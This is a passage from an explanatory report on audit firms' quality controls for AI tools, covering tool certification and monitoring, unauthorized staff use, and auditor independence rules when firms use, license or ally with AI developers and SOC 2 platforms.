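| How the team confirmed that it loaded all 600 leases | Who approved the tool, and when |
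| The tool's saved output, any corrections and the reviewer's name | Later changes and repeat tests |

All six firms made audit teams responsible for confirming that data entered into a tool was complete and accurate, but some certification documents did not state this explicitly. If the retail chain supplied only 580 of its 600 leases, reading all 580 correctly would not reveal that 20 were missing.

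The saved output matters because the vendor may have retired the model by the time an inspector opens the file.

American firms must keep audit files for seven years, but the September amendments cut the retention period for quality control records from seven years to five. A firm that stored the lease tool's test results only as quality control records could destroy them while it still holds an audit file that relies on them. Firms can avoid this by keeping test results for as long as they keep any audit file that refers to them.

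### Monitoring after release

The FRC's most significant finding was that none of the six firms formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly monitored how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licenses. One firm compared usage with targets.

Usage targets can mislead firms that don't also measure quality. A tool that saves time by missing errors might be as popular as one that finds them, and a firm that rewards use alone would promote both. The FRC encouraged firms to develop policies or metrics to help them invest in useful tools and identify those that don't help.

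A firm could start by counting how many of the lease tool's readings reviewers corrected, how many flagged leases turned out to matter and how often staff ignored a flag. It could then have someone reread a random sample of the leases that reviewers had passed. The firm would need this sample because a fall in corrections might mean either that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking.

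A firm's ordinary inspections of finished audits are unlikely to do this job. Under QC 1000, a firm must inspect at least one completed engagement for each partner in a cycle, and must justify a cycle longer than three years. Suppose the 30 partners each complete ten audits a year, and 15 of the 300 audits use the lease tool. On a three-year cycle, the firm would inspect ten audits a year. If the tool's users were spread at random, there is a 59% chance that none of those ten audits would have used it:

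P(no inspected audit used the tool) = 285/300 × 284/299 × … × 276/291 ≈ 0.59

The firm can easily do better by deliberately selecting audits that used the tool, as long as it has a record of which ones did.

### When the tool changes or fails

Most of the six firms recertified a tool only when someone changed it. They generally relied on each tool's owner to notice changes that called for new tests. Two firms asked owners to confirm once a year whether there had been significant changes or problems, and one required recertification at least every three years.

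These arrangements depend on the owner knowing about the change. The FRC thought owners usually would, because they help approve changes. They are less likely to know when an AI tool runs on a vendor's servers, because the vendor may replace the underlying model without asking anyone at the audit firm. A three-year limit is also far too long when AI companies release several models a year. A more reliable control is to run the same 50 test leases through the tool every month and investigate if the results shift.

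When a tool fails on one audit, the amended QC 1000 requires the firm to check other audits for similar deficiencies only if the failure resulted or could result in insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Firms therefore don't have to chase trivial errors. If the lease tool missed an extension option worth $600,000 in future rent, the firm would probably still have to check other audits under the "could result" wording, at least if that sum mattered at the company being audited.

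Another amendment lets a firm consider its other safeguards when deciding whether a weakness in its quality system counts as a deficiency. A firm that failed to retest the lease tool after an update could argue that human review covered the same risk. That argument is reasonable if the reviewers catch most errors, but few firms are likely to know what share their reviewers catch.

The PCAOB also dropped a rule that would have required firms auditing more than 100 listed companies to have an outsider evaluate their main judgments about their own quality systems. The PCAOB says the amendments reduce costs without weakening investor protection. But the change removes one person who might have asked a large firm how it knows that its AI tools work.

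Only some of the UK firms had written policies for retiring a tool. The FRC expected few retirements but thought newer technology might make them more frequent. To retire the lease tool, the firm would have to cancel the subscription, find every audit still using the tool, decide whether finished audits need to be reviewed again, have the vendor delete the clients' leases, and keep the records that old audit files depend on.

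### How current the inspection findings are

The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, a year before it published the review. The firms then used generative AI only for assistance, such as chatbots, and not in tools that gather audit evidence. The findings therefore describe how firms controlled conventional software and older forms of machine learning. Firms may since have fixed some of the weaknesses and started to use much more capable tools.

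American evidence from the same period is similar. In July 2024, PCAOB staff described conversations with a limited number of audit firms and companies. The firms said they used generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, and expected their staff to supervise AI-assisted work as closely as any other work. The PCAOB staff were not reporting inspection results.

The FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews* appears to list no review of generative AI tools since the certification review. The FRC has instead issued guidance, including a March 2026 document on generative and agentic AI. It has separately looked at how the same six firms assess resources from their networks and vendors, and was pleased that some had been proactive in identifying and assessing these resources with their global networks.

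Inspectors are paying more attention to the systems in which AI tools operate. The FRC (2026) now combines its assessment of firms' quality systems with inspections of individual audit files in one annual review, and describes the systems as the foundation of audit quality. In the United States, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis has also proposed focusing inspections on quality control. This approach suits AI because one faulty tool can affect hundreds of audits, and inspectors who open a few files may not see the pattern. But a firm can have excellent certification forms for a tool that misreads leases, so inspectors would still need to test some output themselves.

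### Why staff use tools the firm has not approved

These controls apply only to tools that the firm knows about. Thirty-five percent of tax and audit staff told Thomson Reuters that they used unauthorized AI tools. Some of them may work at firms that never wrote a policy, so the figure does not show how often staff defy a ban. It still suggests that at a firm with 20 staff, several are likely to be using unauthorized tools.

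The FRC found that the large UK firms generally did not check whether audit teams used only authorized tools. The firms relied on prevention, such as blocking unauthorized downloads and remotely removing old versions of tools from staff laptops. These measures would not stop staff from using a chatbot in a web browser, because it needs no download. A firm can also block the chatbot's website, but an accountant can still photograph a document with a personal phone and upload it from there.

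Bans also fail because people still have reasons to use the tool. Someone with a deadline who knows a chatbot can summarize a contract in a minute may see the ban as an obstacle, especially if the approved tool is worse or approval takes months.

A ban on AI tools can make any use that continues more dangerous. A trainee who secretly drafts a memo with a chatbot has a good reason to leave that out of the audit file. The reviewer then reads the memo as the trainee's own work and doesn't look for invented sources or missing clauses.

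According to the AUASB material, the quality standards allow a firm to prohibit an application until the firm has approved it, or to set rules for teams that want to use an unapproved one. These rules could require the team to make the same checks on data, confidentiality and output that the firm would make centrally. A firm could therefore ban client data from all unapproved tools, let staff try them on public or invented information, and promise a decision on any requested tool within two weeks.

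Firms should still monitor AI use, because staff who have permission to use it may be tempted to take shortcuts. Network records can show which AI sites staff visit from office computers, but not what they do on their phones. I suspect a good approved tool reduces unapproved use more than any of these restrictions, but there is little published evidence comparing the two.

### What a small practice can do

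The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes much of the audit market beyond the leading firms as waiting before committing significant money to AI, while it weighs the costs, risks and regulatory implications. Waiting is sensible for an expensive platform, but these firms still need controls because AI is also built into ordinary accounting software and available on employees' phones.

The quality standards allow simple systems. IFAC's *Quality Management Toolkit* (2025) notes that, under paragraph 17 of ISQM 1, some requirements will not be relevant to some firms, and it marks the guidance that applies to sole practitioners without staff. In the AUASB material, a less complex firm might use one commercial application and need only simple procedures for approving access and installing updates. Under the PCAOB's guidance, a small firm's risk assessment may involve a few people and infrequent meetings,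 but the PCAOB warns that a purchased template may miss the firm's own risks.

ICAEW's *ISQM 1 and evaluating resources from service providers* counts audit software, data analytics and training as resources a firm may need to assess when an outside business supplies them. Accountancy Europe's *Generative AI in audit and assurance* (2026) discusses the uses and risks of generative AI for small firms.

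A practice without technical staff could begin with a list of every tool it uses that contains AI, including features inside its bookkeeping and tax software. For each one, it could note:

- what the tool is for and what client data it receives
- where the contract covers confidentiality and training
- who may use it
- when someone last tested it, and what it got wrong

A practice can test an AI tool without programming. It can make up 20 invoices or leases, or use old ones if the clients have agreed. It should include the awkward types it meets, such as a handwritten credit note or a lease with two amendments. Someone then runs the documents through the tool, compares its answers with the correct ones and repeats the test every few months or after a major update.

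A small test mainly shows which kinds of document a tool handles badly, and it cannot establish that the tool is accurate. A tool that misreads one document in seven would still get all 20 documents in a test right about 5% of the time, so a clean result does not justify skipping review. A wrong figure harms a client just as much when the practice is small.

Monitoring is harder for someone who works alone. Under QC 1000, people generally cannot monitor their own work, but the September amendments let firms assign certain quality control roles to outsiders. ISQM 1 also allows a firm to hire an outside reviewer. Two sole practitioners could review a few of each other's finished jobs every year, including some that used AI, which would take each of them perhaps two days. They would need a confidentiality agreement and, under the IESBA Code, preferably the clients' authorization, because each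 would see the other's client files.

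## Independence when auditors and their clients use or sell AI

An audit firm may have to withhold an AI tool from a company it audits, even if the firm has vetted and tested the tool and trained its staff to use it. An audit opinion is of little use to a bank or an investor if the auditor made the company's decisions, kept its books, ran its systems or went into business with it. AI makes it easier for auditors to do these things without noticing, because a firm can now give a client software that keeps working after the accountants leave.

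The IESBA Code's independence rules cover any technology, from a spreadsheet macro to an AI agent. The version that IRBA adopted in South Africa applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

### Decisions that belong to management

Paragraph R400.20 bans a firm, or any other firm in its network, from taking on a management responsibility for an audit client, and no safeguard makes doing so acceptable. The Code's examples include authorizing transactions, controlling bank accounts and deciding which of the auditor's own recommendations to follow.

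An auditor may still give advice, as long as management makes the decisions. Under R400.21, management must name someone with suitable skill, knowledge and experience to oversee the work, evaluate the results and take responsibility for acting on them. That person must understand the results but does not have to be able to produce them.

Under paragraph 400.21 A1, both rules apply however much or little technology the firm uses. Suppose an audit firm's agent matches a client's invoices to deliveries and pays those that agree. The firm has authorized those transactions through its software, even though none of its accountants approved a payment. If the agent only prepares the payments and the client's finance manager releases them, the client still makes the decision, provided the manager actually reviews the payments. The Code sets no minimum for that review. A manager who releases 2,000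 payments with one click is as exposed to automation bias as an auditor who accepts a draft without reading it.

Auditors can also gradually take on management's role without selling anything. According to Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants*, client managers increasingly ask for the insights that auditors now get from full sets of data. One regulator warned that a firm could give a little more detail each year until it had taken on a management responsibility without realizing it.

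Earlier in 2026, the FRC was still considering how to treat AI-derived insights that auditors share with companies, and it published guidance on 16 November. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the guidance explains the existing Ethical Standard and adds no requirements. The guidance covers auditors who pass on insights and auditors who give a company access to technology so that it can generate its own. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FRC sees more risk when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit.

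Suppose an auditor's AI tool reads a UK retailer's leases and finds that the company's controls have missed dozens of extension options. Auditing standards require the auditor to report significant control deficiencies to the board, so reporting them is part of the audit and doesn't threaten independence. The tool also lists 40 leases that the retailer could end next year. Mentioning these once probably needs no formal review, because the auditor read the leases to support the audit opinion and the FRC does not expect a written assessment of every insight.

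A monthly list of shops worth closing would be different. Wraight describes four threats in the guidance, and this list could create all of them:

- management, because the auditor would in effect help to run the business
- self-review, if the retailer used the list in accounts that the auditor then checked
- self-interest, if the retailer lacked such a tool and the list looked like a demonstration meant to win future work
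- familiarity, because regular advice on matters unrelated to the audit could make the auditor seem too close to management

The guidance is sensible, but it depends heavily on whether work forms part of the audit. Using an AI tool to read a whole lease costs a firm little more than using it to read the rent clause, so the firm could design its audit procedures to collect more than the opinion requires and then describe everything it found as a by-product of the audit.

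### Checking the firm's own work

A self-review threat arises when the audit team has to rely on the result of another service the firm provided. The Code lists technology that a firm developed with its own expertise or judgment as one possible source of the threat. An auditor who checks an AI tool's reading of a lease during the audit does not face this threat, because the reading is part of the audit work.

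Before providing another service to an audit client, a firm has to consider two questions under R600.15:

1. Could the results form part of, or affect, the client's accounting records, its financial reporting controls or the financial statements?
2. Would the audit team evaluate or rely on the firm's work when auditing those statements?

If the answer to both questions is yes and the client is a public interest entity, R600.17 bans the service. For other clients, the firm may be able to use safeguards.

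The same independence rules apply when a firm licenses technology to an audit client, if this amounts to providing a service, and when it licenses technology to another business that uses it to serve the firm's audit clients. For example, a firm barred from keeping an audit client's books could not license its bookkeeping agent to an outsourcing company that uses it to keep them.

Under R601.5, a firm may keep the books of an audit client that is not a public interest entity only if the work is routine or mechanical and the firm addresses any remaining threat. Routine work needs little or no professional judgment, and the client must already have made any judgments it involves. Automation alone does not make work routine. Paragraph 601.5 A2 directs firms to consider what the technology does and produces, and whether the service relies on the firm's expertise or judgment. Using software to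 calculate depreciation from a useful life the client chose would probably be routine, but using it to choose the useful life would not.

### Holding the client's records

Running a client's systems is also a management responsibility. Under paragraph 606.3 A1, a firm assumes this responsibility if it provides the only access to a client's information system, supplies backups or security for it, or stores records without which the client's own would be incomplete. Paragraph 606.3 A2 excludes receiving and keeping data for the audit, so an auditor can load a client's ledger into an AI tool for testing without becoming the client's record keeper.

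Under a similar AICPA rule, a firm that hosts an audit client's data loses its independence because it has in effect taken responsibility for internal control over that data, according to AICPA & CIMA's *3 FAQs on the hosting services ethics interpretation* (2019). The client needs enough records for another accountant to take over, including supporting schedules such as depreciation. A firm may exchange files through an online portal but must end access to them within a reasonable time.

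According to AICPA & CIMA, a firm is not hosting cloud software if the client pays for it and the license is in the client's name. Accounting firms often buy AI bookkeeping products in bulk and set them up for each client, but an audit client should buy its own subscription and give the firm access to it.

An AI agent can also leave a client's records incomplete in a way the 2019 advice did not cover. Suppose the ledger sits in the client's account, but the reasons for each classification exist only in the agent's memory, which the firm controls. If the client changed accountants, it would have the entries without the explanations. I think a cautious firm would treat these explanations like a depreciation schedule and give the client a copy.

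### An agent that classifies a bakery's transactions

Suppose the bakery wants a loan for a second shop and the bank asks for audited accounts. The firm that keeps the bakery's books agrees to do the audit too. The firm's AI agent reads the bank feed and assigns each of the year's 4,000 transactions to an account, such as flour, wages or rent. The bakery is not a public interest entity, so the firm can do both jobs if the agent's work is routine.

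The agent classifies 3,700 transactions by following a list that the owner approved. For example, the list assigns payments to the electricity company to utilities. This is close to one of the Code's examples of routine work.

The other 300 don't fit the list, and one of them is an $18,000 payment to an oven maker. If the payment was for a repair, it is an expense this year. If it was for an improvement that will last ten years, the bakery can expense $1,800 a year instead. A bakery that earned $60,000 before this payment would report a profit of $42,000 in the first case and $58,200 in the second. The bank might lend on one figure and not the other, so an agent that chooses between them has made a decision that belongs to the owner.

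The test requires the client to have already made any judgments the work involves, and the owner has not decided what the $18,000 was for. The firm might argue that it used no judgment of its own because an AI company trained the model, but that addresses only the other part of the test.

The firm can solve this by having the agent send the 300 transactions to the owner with the invoices attached. At a minute each, reviewing them would take the owner five hours a year. The agent may explain the difference between a repair and an improvement, because advice is allowed, but it would be better not to preselect an answer that a busy owner will accept without checking.

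In the United States, the AICPA Code has much the same effect. A firm loses its independence if it determines or changes the classification of an audit client's transactions without first getting the client's approval. An agent that posts entries immediately and sends the owner a list at the end of the month would fail this test, even if the owner agreed with every entry.

The firm must still address the self-review threat from the routine work. The Code suggests having people outside the audit team do the bookkeeping, or having a reviewer who was not involved check the work. Both safeguards assume that a different person will judge the work independently. If the audit team's software runs on the same model as the bookkeeping agent, it may misclassify the same payment in the same way, and the auditor will take the agreement as confirmation that the entry is correct. Someone on the audit team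 should therefore read the invoices for large or unusual items. A sole practitioner with no colleague to provide either safeguard should probably do only the bookkeeping or only the audit.

### The same agent at a listed retailer

The US-listed retail chain with 600 leases now asks its audit firm for the same agent. The agent's classifications would enter the accounting records, and the audit team would have to rely on or test them, so the answer to both questions in R600.15 is yes. Because the chain is a public interest entity, R600.17 bans the service. A list approved by the chain's finance department wouldn't help, because the exception for routine bookkeeping covers only companies that are not public interest entities. The ban applies if the service "might" create a self-review threat, so the firm cannot justify the service by saying the amounts are small.

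SEC rules lead to the same result. They bar an auditor from keeping an audit client's books unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures.

The audit firm can still use the agent in its own work. The firm could have it classify the chain's transactions independently, compare the results with the company's ledger and investigate the differences. The software and data would be the same as in the banned service, but the company would have made its own classifications first. Independence becomes a problem again if the company starts waiting for the auditor's list of differences before closing its books each month, because the auditor's test would then be replacing a control that the company should run itself.

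The firm could also provide an agent that sorts customers' complaints about late deliveries, if the results don't feed into the accounts. US law would require the audit committee to approve the service in advance, and the chain's managers would still have to decide how to respond to the complaints.

A growing company can move from one set of rules to the other. If the bakery became a large chain and prepared to list its shares, the firm would have to reassess bookkeeping that had been acceptable for years. It would be wise to move that work elsewhere well before the first year the listing documents cover.

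### Buying, reselling and building AI with a client

An audit firm's independence can also be at risk when its audit client makes the AI. The IESBA Code bans a close business relationship with an audit client unless the firm's financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides. Examples in paragraph 520.3 A2 include reselling each other's products, marketing a joint package and jointly developing something to sell. Under 520.3 A3, licensing a product to or from a client might also create such a relationship, depending on the facts.

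Under paragraph 520.6 A1 of the Code, a firm does not usually threaten its independence by licensing an audit client's technology in the normal course of business and at arm's length. A very large purchase might threaten it, and the Code suggests making such a deal smaller.

For companies that file accounts with the SEC, the general test of auditor independence in the SEC's *Amendments to Rule 2-01, Qualifications of Accountants* is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would consider the auditor capable of objective judgment. A more specific rule bans auditors from having any direct business relationship with an audit client, or any material indirect one. The ban doesn't cover providing professional services to the client or buying from it as an ordinary customer.

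| Arrangement with an audit client | IESBA Code | SEC rules |
|---|---|---|
| The firm buys the client's AI for its own use | Usually acceptable, unless the purchase is unusually large | Acceptable for an ordinary customer |
| The firm resells or markets the client's AI | Only if insignificant to both sides | Not independent |
| The firm and the client build an AI product to sell | Only if insignificant to both sides | Not independent |
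| The firm licenses its own AI to the client | Depends on the facts, and the rules on other services may apply | Depends on what the tool does |

The SEC has enforced the independence rule over software before. EY built and marketed payroll and tax software with PeopleSoft, a business software company it audited. In 2004 an SEC administrative judge barred EY from accepting new SEC-registered audit clients for six months. If the software had been AI agents, the arrangement would look much like a modern alliance.

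The purchase exemption depends on the commercial relationship, not on how the firm uses the product. EY has long audited Alphabet, Google's parent company, and may buy Google's Gemini models like any other customer. But if EY used Gemini to read Alphabet's contracts during the audit, Alphabet would be supplying a tool used to test its own accounts. An outsider might reasonably be uneasy about this, even though there is no reason to assume that Google would tamper with the results. EY could easily avoid the problem by using another developer's model on that audit.

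### Alliances with AI developers

Several large accounting firms have business ties to AI companies that go beyond buying their products. In 2024 PwC became OpenAI's first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, an arrangement the Code lists as a close business relationship. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that KPMG would embed Anthropic's Claude in the platform that houses most of its non-audit services, and that Deloitte and PwC also had deals with Anthropic (quoted in The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals*, 2026). In July KPMG (2026) announced a strategic alliance with OpenAI, which named it an "Elite Partner", the highest tier in OpenAI's partner network. The two companies plan to rebuild KPMG's software for public sector clients with OpenAI's technology.

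These relationships make it very hard for KPMG to audit OpenAI or Anthropic. Joint products and marketing go well beyond what an ordinary customer does, and under SEC rules even a small direct business relationship can be a problem. The relationships do not affect the independence of KPMG's audits of clients that have no connection with either developer, such as an unrelated bank.

Private companies generally have no duty to say who audits them. According to Slashdot's *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?*, OpenAI declined to name its auditor to the Financial Times in late 2025, and a person close to the company said only that the auditor was one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). In May 2026 Francine McKenna, who writes The Dig, argued that a reader could identify Anthropic's auditor by eliminating the firms with business alliances. Of the Big Four, that would leave EY, though McKenna did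 not name it.

This inference is clever but weak. A firm that only buys Claude for its staff is an ordinary customer and can still be the auditor, so the answer depends on contract terms that news stories rarely describe. A company also doesn't have to choose a Big Four firm.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) showed on 26 October 2026 that the company had applied to list on Nasdaq. A public registration statement must include audited accounts and a signed report that names the audit firm. A private company's auditor can follow the AICPA Code, which allows joint business arrangements that are immaterial to both sides. When a company wants to sell shares to the public, its auditor must meet the SEC's stricter independence rule, which also covers a period before the company files. Mondaq's *SEC proposes updating auditor independence framework* described a plan to shorten that period for US companies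 filing for the first time, which the SEC adopted in 2020. The full SEC rules now cover the last complete fiscal year before the first filing and everything after it. For a company with a calendar fiscal year that first filed in 2026, an alliance its auditor signed in 2025 could therefore be a problem.

An auditor's independence can also depend on its clients' investments in other technology companies. SEC rules treat a company as part of an audit client if the client has significant influence over it and it is material to the client. Deloitte audits Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Deloitte might therefore have to treat OpenAI as part of an audit client and avoid reselling its products, even if another firm audits OpenAI.

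The firms publish little about how they handle such conflicts. KPMG's US marketing material routinely carries a notice that some services may not be permissible for its audit clients. The notice protects audit clients that might buy a KPMG product, but investors can't learn from it how the firm decides whether to ally with a developer or audit it. KPMG may have a financial reason to prefer the alliance. Its tax and legal revenue grew nearly 8% in 2025, to $9.3 billion, compared with 6% for audit and 3% for advisory, according to the same Wall Street Journal story.

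An alliance also gives a firm a reason to recommend the vendor's AI to the companies it audits. The AICPA Code bars firms from taking commissions for recommending products to audit clients. A firm may receive less obvious benefits, such as a higher tier in the vendor's partner program, so it should tell audit clients about the alliance whenever it discusses AI with them.

### Whether the SEC will change its rules

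Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in December 2025 that AI was putting increasing pressure on auditor independence and that SEC staff were beginning to explore whether the rules needed updating (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*). His statement has no legal force. According to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026), his concerns included business relationships that involve AI.

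Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Hohl suggested the PCAOB could revise or rescind the independence rules it adopted on a temporary basis more than two decades ago, some of which conflict with newer SEC rules. By June, the SEC's staff were updating their published answers to common questions for the first time in about six years. They were still in "listening mode" on AI, according to Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

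McKenna sees these plans as an attempt to dismantle investor protection. Hohl denies any intention to weaken the rules and says some companies have too few auditors to choose from. Ho reports that an audit committee told Hohl that independence restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. Large multinationals generally need a Big Four auditor, and an AI developer that allies with three of those firms has only one left to audit it.

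The developers and the accounting firms helped to create the shortage by signing the alliances. A company that expects to go public can keep one or two large firms free of business ties, though it loses some sales partners. Loosening the rule would shift the burden to investors, who had no say in the deals. Clearer guidance on where buying AI ends and a business relationship begins is easier to justify, because firms now buy, customize and resell the same models under overlapping contracts.

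### Platforms that steer SOC examinations

Accountants also issue SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which give their opinion on a service provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AI vendors show these reports to customers, and an accounting firm may rely on one when deciding whether a vendor can protect client data. If the accountant who issued the report was not independent, the firm's vetting of the vendor is less reliable than it appears.

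Many companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations with software that connects to their systems, monitors their controls and gathers evidence. Some vendors of this software also have business arrangements with the accountants who perform the examinations. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy warned that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of SOC work. In April the AICPA's ethics staff issued guidance on these arrangements, which the journal's *SOC engagements* summarizes.

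Suppose a platform sells a start-up a $15,000 package that includes software, a SOC examination and a promise of a report within three weeks. The platform sends the examination to a small accounting firm that gets 70 of its 100 SOC clients from the platform. The accountant finds that the start-up never removed former employees' access to its systems. Reporting this could delay the start-up's sales and annoy the platform, which could send future customers to another firm.

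The AICPA guidance identifies a threat at almost every point in this example. The accountant must set the examination fee, and independence may suffer if a platform controls it or ties it to other services. Depending on one platform for referrals creates a self-interest threat, even if no money changes hands. A fixed deadline can override the accountant's judgment about how much evidence to gather. The guidance also warns about contracts that let the platform observe the examination, charge the accountant for access to evidence, or ban "disparagement" in terms broad enough to stop the accountant from reporting a problem to the client.

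The accountant must be independent of the platform as well as the start-up if the platform counts as a "responsible party" under the attestation standards. Whether it does depends on the services it provides and the scope of the examination. A platform that operates some of the start-up's controls is more likely to qualify than one that only stores screenshots. If the platform belongs to the accounting firm's network, the accountant must also consider the platform's own interests.

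A platform can worsen the conflict that has always existed because companies choose and pay the accountants who examine them. A dissatisfied company can replace its own accountant, but a platform can take away most of a small firm's business. The guidance names no platform and gives no figures on how often this has happened. It tells accountants to decline or end an engagement when safeguards cannot solve the problem, but an accountant who depends on one platform for 70% of the work would find that hard.

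The IESBA Code's rules for assurance work other than audits and reviews are narrower than its audit rules. A firm may take on a management responsibility that is unrelated to the subject of its assurance report. It could run a company's recruitment system and give an opinion on the company's carbon emissions, provided it doesn't also audit the accounts. It would face a self-review threat if it designed or operated the company's security controls and then reported on them. An accounting firm that sells its own compliance software, with an AI agent that finds and fixes weak controls, would face the same threat with every customer whose controls it also examined.

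A firm that relies on an AI vendor's SOC 2 report can ask the vendor who chose the accountant, who set the fee and whether a compliance platform arranged the examination. A report sold as a package with the platform is not necessarily bad, but the firm should read the description of the tests and results before relying on the opinion.
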